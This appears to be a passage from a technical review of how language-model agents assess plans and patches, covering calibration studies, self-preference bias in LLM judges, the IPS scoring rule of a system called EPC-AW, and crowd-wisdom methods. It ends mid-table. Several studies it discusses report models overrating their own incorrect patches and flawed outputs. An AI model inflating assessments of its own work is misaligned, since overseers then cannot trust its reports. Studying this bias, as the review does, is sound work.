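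Asking for a probability would also make the scores easier to check. Calculating ECE for scores out of 5 requires first deciding what success rate each score should correspond to.

### Fresh contexts and independent scores

Where in a conversation a model scores its work can matter as much as what it is asked. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave their ratings in the same response as the patch, in their next turn, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch. The AUROC was 0.89 in the same response, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.99 in the new conversation. Scoring in the original conversation raised ratings most for incorrect patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference.

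An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than reviewers have achieved on harder software tasks, so the benefit of a new conversation may be smaller elsewhere. But having the Planner score its plans in a separate call, with the plans presented as input, adds little overhead. EPC-AW uses separate calls for scoring.

Assessors should also score the plans before they see one another's scores. Suppose the Planner gives a plan a 5 and the Diagnoser would give it a 2. If the Diagnoser reads the Planner's score and argument first, it might give a 4. The two agents would then appear to agree, even if the Diagnoser had learned nothing new about the bridge. It may also have had a good reason to change its score, such as a source in the Planner's argument that it had missed. Readers can't tell which happened from the final scores alone. Collecting the scores first and sharing the evidence afterwards preserves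 the original disagreement and still lets the agents correct one another.

EPC-AW keeps its agents' scores independent in this sense. But each agent scores all nine plans in one call, so its score for one plan may depend on the others in the list.

### Estimates before, during and after execution

Kaddour and colleagues tested how an agent's estimate of an attempt's chance of success changes with the information and instructions it is given. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that require changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. For each attempt, other agents running on the same model, which could read the code but not change it, estimated the probability of success.

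One agent made its estimate before the work began, from the task and the existing code. Others made theirs when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. After the attempt, a standard reviewer estimated how likely the patch was to be correct, and another reviewer had to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimate made before the work with the standard reviewer's, taking the average, minimum or maximum of the two.

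| Estimate | GPT AUROC | GPT ECE | Gemini AUROC | Gemini ECE | Claude AUROC | Claude ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Standard review | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Average of before and standard | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
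| Maximum of the two | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

None of these estimates separates successful attempts from failed ones well, and all are badly calibrated. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 0.7, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the outcomes slightly better than the standard reviews did, even though the reviewers had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

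This pattern may be due to chance. GPT's AUROC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the standard review, and Gemini had only 22 successes to rank. If the pattern is real, it might be worth asking an assessor how hard a sub-goal is before showing it the plan.

The agents became less confident as they worked, regardless of whether the work was going well. A quarter of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 0.58. By the last check it had fallen to 0.17, which was underconfident. GPT's fell from 0.67 to 0.47, which improved its ECE from 0.32 to 0.19 but left its AUROC at 0.53. Gemini was the exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Average confidence in successful attempts stayed within 0.05 of average confidence in failed ones throughout.

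The bug-finding prompt gave the best ECE for every model. For GPT, it lowered the estimates by almost the same amount on good and bad patches. For Gemini, the estimates fell by 0.18 on failed patches and 0.05 on successful ones, and for Claude by 0.16 and 0.08. This pattern would be expected if the reviewers were finding real bugs, although neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). In one case, a standard reviewer gave 85% to a failed one-line patch that added a missing identifier to a library catalogue. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, saw that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch 25%. Bug-finding reviews took nearly twice as many steps as standard ones and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

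### Recalibration, minimum and maximum

A developer can also lower overconfident estimates without asking for another review. Platt scaling converts an estimate s into a new probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

where a and b are chosen to fit past outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this to GPT's standard reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They conclude that for GPT the prompt adds nothing that recalibration could not.

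The ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds. Kaddour and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tasks for fitting a and b. If they fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 tasks, we should expect a very low ECE, because the fit makes the average estimate match the success rate. GPT's standard reviews barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve is probably almost flat, giving most tasks a probability close to 35%. Platt scaling with a positive a leaves the AUROC at 0.58 because it doesn't change how the estimates are ranked.

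Taking the minimum of two estimates improves calibration for a similar reason. The minimum is never higher than the standard reviewer's estimate, so using it lowers the average estimate, which helps when estimates are too high. This lowered ECE relative to standard review by 0.10 for GPT, 0.06 for Claude and 0.01 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues write that the more cautious of two conflicting estimates is usually correct, but on tasks that fail 65–78% of the time, that would often be true even if neither estimate contained any information.

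Taking the maximum of the two estimates gave worse calibration than standard review for all three models, but the best AUROC in the table for GPT and Claude. The maximum is low only when both estimates are low, so the higher AUROC would make sense if doubt is more informative when both agents share it. The evidence is thin, since GPT's AUROC of 0.68 is well within the confidence interval for the estimate made before the work. Still, a system that always executes its top-ranked plan may need a different way of combining scores from one that rejects plans below a fixed threshold.

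### Agreement among the three models

With 50% as the dividing line between predicting success and failure, the three models also agreed less often in the bug-finding reviews (44% of tasks) than before the work (87%). The share of agreements that were correct rose from 13% to 38%. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as productive disagreement that "surfaces genuine uncertainty".

Of the 100 tasks, the models agreed on a correct prediction for about 11 and an incorrect one for about 76 before the work. In the bug-finding reviews, they agreed on a correct prediction for about 17 and an incorrect one for about 27. The share of agreements that were correct rose mostly because the models agreed on wrong predictions less often.

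Some of this would happen if the models simply became more pessimistic. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so nearly every agreement must have been a prediction of success. Kaddour and colleagues do not define a correct agreement, but presumably all three predictions must come true. An agreement on success is then correct only if all three models solve the task, which can happen on at most 22% of the tasks because Gemini solved no more than that. An agreement on failure is correct whenever all three models fail, which is much more common.

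To see how far pessimism alone could go, assume that the estimates carry no information about individual tasks. The 13% of correct agreements before the work would then mean that all three models solve about 13% of the tasks. Let f be the share of agreements that predict failure and F the share of tasks that all three models fail. The expected share of correct agreements is

f · F + (1 − f) · 0.13

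The success rates limit F. The models had 35 + 22 + 27 = 84 successes in total. The 13 tasks that all three solved account for 39 of these, and the remaining 45 successes can cover at most 45 other tasks. The models therefore solved at most 58 different tasks, and at least 42 were solved by none of them. If the models' successes overlap as much as possible, 64 tasks remain unsolved. With F between 0.42 and 0.64, the share of correct agreements reaches 0.38 when f is between 0.86 and 0.49.

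So the models could have produced the entire improvement without any insight into particular tasks if somewhere between half and six-sevenths of their agreements in the bug-finding reviews were predictions of failure. Kaddour and colleagues do not report that share. The average bug-finding estimate was 0.61 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for Claude, so pessimism could explain all of the improvement or only part of it.

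The comparison changes the timing as well as the prompt. Before the work, all three models assessed the same task. In the bug-finding reviews, each assessed a patch written by its own model, so they may have disagreed because the patches differed in quality. The result is therefore weak evidence about cross-agent disagreement, where several assessors score the same plan.

### Whether models favour their own work

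If models overrate their own output, a Planner is a poor judge of its plans, and so is any other agent running on the same model. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this on a sample of 25. GPT gave its own patches an average score of 0.74 and Gemini's 0.51, which they describe as self-preference. Gemini gave its own patches 0.72 and GPT's 0.91. Both models therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT did solve more tasks. The same pattern would also be expected from two overconfident judges without self-preference.

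Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for a related problem in studies of self-preference. These studies often have a judge choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, and count each vote for the wrong answer as bias. But the judge has already failed on that question, so it may not know which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own answer with a wrong answer from a third model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

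The remaining 10% was unevenly spread. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more than in the control. Llama 3.3 70B did so 21% of the time, slightly less than in the control.

A precise rubric does not eliminate self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether outputs met criteria that a program could verify. For programming problems, the judges predicted whether code would pass each unit test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so this ratio probably compares two low error rates. Most of the other ratios were between 0.8 and 2.2.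 On a set of simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

Some of this bias may come from repeated errors rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem is likely to misread it again when judging its own solution. Either way, a flawed plan gets a high score from the model that made it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they assessed each one against a rubric, which is a reason to score each plan rather than ask which is best. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

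Studies in other settings disagree about whether judges favour their own models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which covers conversations about customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own model family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is closer to planning, since it tests judges on tool calls. GPT-5.4 overrated its own tool calls by 0.012 on average, which is within the range of its average errors on the other four models' calls (−0.024 to +0.034). The test could not rule out a bias in how GPT-5.4 judges the order of the calls.

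Labels naming a plan's author may also affect its score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a common pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the models did not know who had chosen a set. When the sets were labelled, the models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true. This conflicts with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that naming the author has little effect. The effect may depend on the task, but it is easy to leave the author's name out of the prompt anyway.

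In EPC-AW, the same model writes all the plans and acts as all the assessors. Any self-preference should raise the scores of all nine candidates by similar amounts. This would not change the ranking much, but more bad plans would pass a fixed threshold. Disagreement among the assessors would not reveal the bias, because they would all share it.

### Consistency between writing and judging

A model that writes a plan and later scores it should apply the same standard both times. Otherwise, a low score may reflect a change in what counts as "feasible" rather than a problem with the plan. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, ICML 2026) measured this consistency in ten models across 491 concepts. Each model had to produce something with a given property, then judge whether its output had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that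 "none of the above" became the correct answer, then answer the new question. Some models wrote the question correctly but then chose a different answer.

A model that reliably endorses its own output will also endorse its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After controlling for performance on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes (p = 0.036).

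This is a correlation across only ten models, and much of it depends on one of the twelve consistency tests, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges the result. Some of the measured consistency may also come from a general tendency to say yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate from applying a concept consistently. A model that approves everything would look consistent on many such tests but would be useless as an assessor.

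The relationship also disappeared within individual models (p = 0.66). How consistently a model applied a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes involving that concept. Consistency scores might therefore help a developer choose an assessor model, but they would not help that assessor identify which of nine plans is weakly grounded.

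## Combining the scores and what an average hides

Suppose three assessors score two plans from 1 to 5. Plan A gets 5, 5 and 2, and plan B gets 4, 4 and 3. The system will execute only one plan, so it needs a rule for combining each plan's scores into one number. Plan A has the higher mean, at 4.00 against 3.67, but plan B has the higher minimum, at 3 against 2. Plan B also ranks higher if the system subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, which penalises plans whose scores are spread out. The standard deviation is 1.41 for A and 0.47 for B, so A drops to 2.59 and B to 3.20.

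Wang and colleagues call averaging the scores "mean-score aggregation" (MSA) and treat it as a baseline for EPC-AW's own rule. They argue that averaging hides disagreement, which leads a system to choose overconfident, weakly grounded plans. Plan A might be one of these, depending on why one assessor gave it a 2.

### When to believe the low score

Say plan A is to look up the northern bridge's opening year on Wikipedia. The assessor who gave it a 2 may be the only one with a record of that search failing, in which case the 2 is the best-informed score and the two 5s come from assessors who don't know about the failure. Alternatively, all three assessors may have the same notes, and the 2 may be noise because the low scorer misread the page title as a missing parameter.

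To compare the losses, suppose plan A works 80% of the time if the low score is noise and never works if the low score is informative. Plan B works 60% of the time either way.

| Plan executed | Chosen by | Success if the low score is noise | Success if it is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean | 80% | 0% |
| B | Minimum, or mean minus one standard deviation | 60% | 60% |

Using the mean lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points when the low score is informative, while using either of the other two rules lowers it by 20 points when the low score is noise. If q is the probability that the low score is informative, plan A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − q). This beats plan B's 0.6 only if q is below 0.25, so the system should avoid plan A even if the low score is twice as likely to be noise as informative. How much weight to give a low score depends partly on how good the next-best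 plan is. If plan B worked only 20% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

The number of assessors affects both the mean and the minimum. If one assessor knows about the failed search and gives the plan a 2 while all the others give it a 5, the mean is 4.0 with three assessors, 4.4 with five and 4.7 with ten, because each added uninformed assessor reduces the weight of the one useful score. The minimum stays at 2, but more assessors make a mistaken low score more likely. If each assessor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving a good plan a low score, the plan gets at least one low score 27% of the time with three assessors, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Using the minimum also lowers scores overall, which helped calibration but hardly changed the ranking in the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

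Some low scores only reflect a strict assessor. If the Diagnoser gives most plans a 2, its 2 for plan A means little, but under the minimum rule the Diagnoser would effectively choose the plan by itself. In EPC-AW each agent scores all nine candidates, so the system could subtract each agent's average from its scores before combining them. This would show whether a 2 was unusual for that agent. But it would remove real information if the agent was right that most candidates were bad.

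Running the assessors at temperature 0 removes most of the randomness from sampling, but a score can still depend on the plan's position in the list or the wording of a role description. Sending the same prompt again would not reveal this. Having the low scorer rate the plans again in a different order is a better check. If a score of 2 rises to 4, the low score was probably noise.

When the system picks the plan with the highest mean score, that mean also tends to overstate how good the plan is, because the choice favors plans whose errors happened to raise their scores. Suppose nine plans are equally good, each plan gets three scores, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. Each plan's mean then has a standard error of 0.58 points, and the highest of the nine means will be about 0.86 points too high on average.

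### The IPS formula

EPC-AW's own rule is Information-consistency-based Plan Selection (IPS). Let eᵢ be agent i's own score for a plan and pᵢ the average of the scores it predicts for the other two agents. The agent's contribution is

sᵢ = log(eᵢ) − log(pᵢ)

This is positive if the agent rates the plan higher than it expects its peers to, zero if it expects them to agree, and negative if it rates the plan lower. IPS averages the three contributions and executes the plan with the highest result:

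C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

C = log[ (e₁e₂e₃)^(1/3) / (p₁p₂p₃)^(1/3) ]

The cube root of a product of three numbers is their geometric mean, so C is the logarithm of the ratio of the geometric mean of the agents' own scores to the geometric mean of their predictions.

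In the earlier example of repeating a failed Wikipedia search, the agents' own scores were 2, 2 and 5 (geometric mean 2.71), and their average predictions were 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 (geometric mean 3.04). C is the natural logarithm of 2.71/3.04, or −0.11. A plan for which every agent's predictions matched its own score would get 0, so IPS would choose it over repeating the search, which is the sensible choice.

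### Does a higher score mean more consistency?

Wang and colleagues call C "a heuristic measure" of how consistently agents with different information favour a plan, with a higher C indicating greater consistency. In their summary for general readers, they describe the system as testing whether a plan "remains reliable under different information conditions". That suggests a rule that prefers plans with similar scores from every agent.

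The formula does something else. The table gives C, derived from equations 17 to 19 of the paper, for six invented plans, each with three own scores and the three corresponding average predictions. The code Wang and colleagues released could differ from the printed equations, so anyone adopting EPC-AW should check how it computes the score.

| Own scores | Average predictions for peers | C |
|---|---|---|
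| 5, 5, 2 (plan A) | 5, 5, 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 3 (plan B) | 4, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.69 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.20 |

Plans A and B tie if every agent expects its peers to agree with it, even though the scores for A are much more spread out than those for B. Both also tie with a plan that all three agents rate a 5. A plan that every agent rates a 2 beats all of these if every agent expects its peers to give it a 1. C rises when agents score a plan above the predictions, whether or not the agents agree about the plan.

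A measure of consistency should count a surprise in either direction as inconsistency. In IPS, a positive surprise counts in the plan's favour and a negative one counts against it, so the two can cancel. The plan with scores of 4, 2 and 3 has a C of 0 even though one agent likes it and expects the others not to, and another dislikes it and expects the others to like it.

Disagreement among the predictions can even raise C. The last plan in the table gets 3 from everyone, but the agents' average predictions are 1, 3 and 5. Their ordinary mean is 3 and their geometric mean is 2.47, so C is 0.20. If all three predictions had been 3, C would have been 0. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean and falls further below it as the numbers spread out, which is also why spread among the agents' own scores lowers C. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that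 disagreement among predictions has the same effect in the Bayesian truth serum, a related scoring method.

The logarithm also gives small discrepancies more weight on low-rated plans. Suppose all predictions match the agents' own scores, except that one agent predicts one peer will give the plan one point less than it did. If that agent gave the plan a 5, C rises by 0.04. If it gave the plan a 2, C rises by 0.10. C also depends on how the scale is numbered. A plan with own scores of 2 and predictions of 1 has a higher C than one with own scores of 5 and predictions of 3 (0.69 against 0.51). If the same five ratings were numbered 3 to 7, the second plan would have the higher C (0.34 against 0.29), with no change in any agent's opinion.

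IPS would work better if the agents made roughly the same predictions for every plan. The denominator would then be roughly constant, and IPS would rank plans by the geometric mean of their own scores, which favours high scores and mildly penalises spread. It would choose a plan rated 4, 4 and 4 over plan A, although both have a mean of 4. Plan A would still narrowly beat plan B, at 3.68 against 3.63. The scale's upper limit also helps good plans a little, because an agent that gives a plan a 5 cannot predict that its peers will rate the plan higher, so its contribution to the plan's IPS is never negative.

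But constant predictions seem unlikely in EPC-AW. Because an agent predicts its peers' scores from its own notes, its predictions will probably follow its own scores quite closely. Much of the information about the plan's quality then cancels out, leaving small differences caused by the role descriptions. If the predictions match exactly for all nine plans, every plan gets 0 and the equations don't specify which to choose. Many programming libraries would return the first plan on the list.

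The choice also affects later rounds. When IPS chooses a different plan from the one the Planner rated highest, EPC-AW treats the difference as a sign that the Planner was overconfident. The Diagnoser then writes a constraint for the Planner's memory, as part of Consistency-guided Epistemic State Refinement (CESR). Suppose all three agents gave one plan a 5 and IPS chose the plan they all gave a 2. The Diagnoser would have to explain what was wrong with the plan that all three preferred, and the Planner would keep that explanation for the rest of the run.

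None of this shows that EPC-AW performs badly, because a system with a flawed selection rule can still complete more tasks. The measured comparison between MSA and IPS is a separate matter.

### The surprisingly popular rule

IPS resembles a method for finding the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" therefore exceeds the actual share of "yes" votes, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular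 answer.

Asking people to predict how others will vote provides information that their votes and confidence do not. Prelec and colleagues prove this with simple models of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the Philadelphia model, 95% of people would vote yes if the statement were true and 67% if it were false. In the Columbia model, 67% would vote yes if it were true and 17% if it were false. Everyone knows these percentages and how likely each statement was to begin with, but not whether either statement is true. Each person uses their own vote as evidence to decide how confident to be and to predict how the others will vote.

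| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only these can get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions, because "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia.

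The same problem affects the mean, the minimum and any penalty for spread. They use only the assessors' own scores, so they give two plans with the same scores the same result, even if only one can work. This is a good reason to collect predictions, as EPC-AW does.

Prelec and colleagues also tested the surprisingly popular rule on people's answers to 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on the capitals and 14% fewer on the general knowledge questions.

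The art experiment shows how voting can make a panel worse than its members. Faced with a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most works are cheap and took this into account when judging an unfamiliar one, so the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. Similarly, three assessors could all give high scores because they know that Wikipedia often has the opening dates of bridges. Their scores would then rest on one general fact, which might not apply to this bridge.

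### What the rule needs to work

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always gives the best answer for the available evidence, but the proof assumes an infinite number of ideal respondents. These respondents must start from the same prior beliefs, know how likely each piece of private evidence would be in each possible world, and have private evidence that is independent given the true answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) also describes the guarantee as holding in the limit as the crowd grows. The respondents must also report honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method is designed for agents who do not answer strategically.

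The rule tolerates some departures from ideal conditions. It gives the same answer if people predict the votes only for the world they think more likely, instead of weighing both. If some people find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, the result moves closer to the majority vote. In simulations, the rule still did well on small samples, though not perfectly.

Three assessors are nevertheless very few. Suppose they predict on average that 80% of assessors will call a plan feasible. The actual share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the plan meets the rule only if all three call it feasible.

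EPC-AW also makes it hard for an informed agent to predict that it will be in the minority. The Philadelphia question works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital realise that others don't. But when the Planner predicts the Diagnoser's score, its prompt still contains the failed searches that the Diagnoser has not kept. If the Planner assumes that the Diagnoser would also take those failures into account, it will predict another low score and there will be no surprise to detect. A better prompt would state which records each peer holds, or at least that peers may not have seen the same evidence.

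The surprisingly popular rule chooses between answers to a single question, such as whether plan A is feasible, whereas IPS compares surprises across nine plans, each with its own predictions. The theorem does not imply that a plan with a larger surprise is more likely to work, because for ideal respondents the correct answer could beat its predicted share by one percentage point or by thirty and be equally correct.

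A system could apply the surprisingly popular rule to plans more directly by asking each assessor whether the action can reach the sub-goal and what share of assessors will say yes. If the share saying yes is lower than the average prediction, the system would treat the plan as infeasible. It would then need another way to choose among the plans that pass. Whether language models can make useful predictions of this kind depends on how correlated their errors are.

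### The Bayesian truth serum

The formula in IPS is closer still to the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. It gives survey respondents an incentive to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the other answers will be distributed. Part of the respondent's reward depends on how accurate the prediction is. The other part, called the information score, depends on the answer:

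information score for answer k = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that all respondents predicted for that answer. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the predicted share is 25%. That answer's information score is log(2), or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

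The plan with own scores of 2 and predictions of 1 also gets 0.69 from IPS, but the two numbers mean different things. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* applies the method to agents' evaluations of one another and counts how many agents give each rating, whereas IPS compares the sizes of the ratings. If a score of 2 is more common than predicted, the truth serum rewards the assessors who gave a 2, which is a reason to think the plan deserves a 2. Under IPS, the same surprise becomes a reason to execute the plan ahead of one that everyone rates a 5.

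The truth serum also relies on conditions that a small group of similar agents is unlikely to meet. Honest answers maximise a respondent's expected score if the others are honest and everyone shares the same prior beliefs. The method also needs enough respondents for the observed shares to be meaningful. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a major drawback and says that even a yes-or-no question about publishing an academic paper would require at least 16 responses. Wang and colleagues cite a version designed for small groups, but the IPS formula is not based on that version's scoring rule.

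*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* describes two situations, identified by Prelec, in which the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. In the first, respondents already have good public information about how everyone will answer. Copies of one model with overlapping notes may be in a similar position, because each can guess what the others will do. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons. Under EPC-AW's rubric, one agent might give a plan a 2 because its parameters are vague, while another gives it a 2 because a similar search has failed. Only the second reason is much evidence about whether the plan can work, but the scores are identical.

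The agents in EPC-AW also receive no payoff for a high information score. Wang and colleagues say that methods of this kind inspired their system, but that they did not adopt the incentives. The guarantee of honesty therefore doesn't carry over to IPS. The later finding by Prelec and colleagues that surprising popularity can indicate the truth might still apply, if the conditions of that result are met.

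### Penalising spread directly

If the aim is to prefer plans that agents with different information rate similarly, the simplest measure is the spread of the agents' own scores. It needs no predictions. But the spread cannot be the only criterion, because a plan rated 1, 1 and 1 has no spread at all. One solution is to subtract a penalty from the mean:

score = mean − w × standard deviation

where w sets how strongly the rule penalises disagreement. The next table compares five rules on plans A and B and three other plans.

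| Scores | Mean | Minimum | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 (plan A) | 4.00 | 2 | 2.59 | 3.29 | 3.68 |
| 4, 4, 3 (plan B) | 3.67 | 3 | 3.20 | 3.43 | 3.63 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 2 | 1.59 | 2.29 | 2.71 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a plan's combined score is its mean rating minus w times the standard deviation. With w = 1, a plan rated 2, 2 and 2 ranks above one rated 5, 2 and 2. This is hard to justify, because every assessor rates the second plan at least as highly as the first. It happens because raising one rating from 2 to 5 increases the mean by 1 but the standard deviation by 1.41. To ensure that a higher rating never lowers a plan's combined score, w must be no more than 1/√(k − 1), where k is the number of assessors. This limit is 0.71 for three assessors and 0.33 for ten.

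The weight w must also exceed 0.35 for plan B to overtake plan A. With three assessors, a weight of 0.5 therefore ranks plan B above plan A without penalising plans for higher scores. These limits assume that the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by k. Some software divides by k − 1 instead, which makes the standard deviation 22% larger for three scores and lowers both limits on w.

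A standard deviation treats unusually high and unusually low scores the same way. This is sensible for the repeated Wikipedia search, where the Diagnoser gave a 5 only because it did not know about the failure. It would be a mistake if the high scorer had found a link to the bridge's archive that the other two had not read. Averaging the mean and the minimum would focus the penalty on low scores. Plan A would get 3.00 and plan B 3.33, while plans rated 5, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 2 would get 2.50 and 2.00. No single assessor could veto a plan, and raising a score would never lower a plan's total.

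Even this rule does not distinguish low scores caused by a failed search from those caused by a misreading. A system that also keeps the assessors' reasons could give a low score more weight when the assessor cites a specific record, such as the page that did not mention the opening year, than when it cites only unclear wording. The reasons should also help with high scores, since an assessor can name the source that it says contains the answer.

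The right weight for a spread penalty depends on how often low scores turn out to be justified, and estimating that requires data on past plans and their outcomes. Wang and colleagues compared IPS with the plain mean but not with the minimum or a penalty for spread. If IPS does better than the mean, that comparison alone cannot show that the improvement came from choosing plans with more consistent scores.

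## What tests on tool-using tasks have found

The main evidence on cross-agent plan scoring comes from experiments on EPC-AW that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The complete system answered more questions correctly than the three baselines on all six benchmarks. It is much less clear that plan scoring was responsible, because choosing plans by IPS without CESR, the part that writes lessons into the Planner's memory, hardly changed accuracy.

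### The EPC-AW experiments

All six benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. Bamboogle questions require combining up to four facts. 2Wiki and HotpotQA questions require combining information from different sources, mostly Wikipedia articles, and in Musique each step depends on the answer to the previous one. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that need web browsing and other tools. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

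The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder-30B, with nine candidates per round and up to ten rounds. Wang and colleagues ran every question three times, had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the answer key, and reported the average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues built EPC-AW and its baselines on AgentFlow, an agent system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*. The "no repair" baseline is unmodified AgentFlow, which executes its plans without checking them for overconfidence. "Retry" checks each new plan against the history of the run and rewrites it if it looks overconfident. "Rollback" makes the same check but can return the whole system to an earlier step and plan again from there. Retry and rollback imitate two published methods whose developers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues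 wrote their own versions, which might perform worse than the originals.

| Benchmark | Questions | No repair | Retry | Rollback | EPC-AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 48.27% | 51.47% | 52.27% | 58.13% |
| 2Wiki | 200 | 39.00% | 42.83% | 44.83% | 51.83% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 48.33% | 51.33% | 56.33% | 61.00% |
| Musique | 200 | 9.33% | 10.67% | 14.00% | 17.33% |
| GAIA | 127 | 7.09% | 9.17% | 10.76% | 15.22% |
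| MedQA | 300 | 67.11% | 71.00% | 71.56% | 74.11% |
| Average | | 36.52% | 39.41% | 41.63% | 46.27% |

On average, EPC-AW was 9.75 percentage points more accurate than no repair and 4.64 points more accurate than rollback. In an average run over all 1,052 questions, it got 98 more right than no repair and 46 more than rollback. The 95% margin of error on each difference is about 40 questions if the two systems' successes are independent, and smaller if they tend to get the same questions right, which is likely. So the improvement is probably not due to chance in which questions were chosen.

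EPC-AW used more computation than the baselines, since writing and scoring several plans roughly doubles token use. No baseline was given the same amount of computation, for example through a second attempt at each question.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four of the benchmarks with two other models.

| Model and method | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
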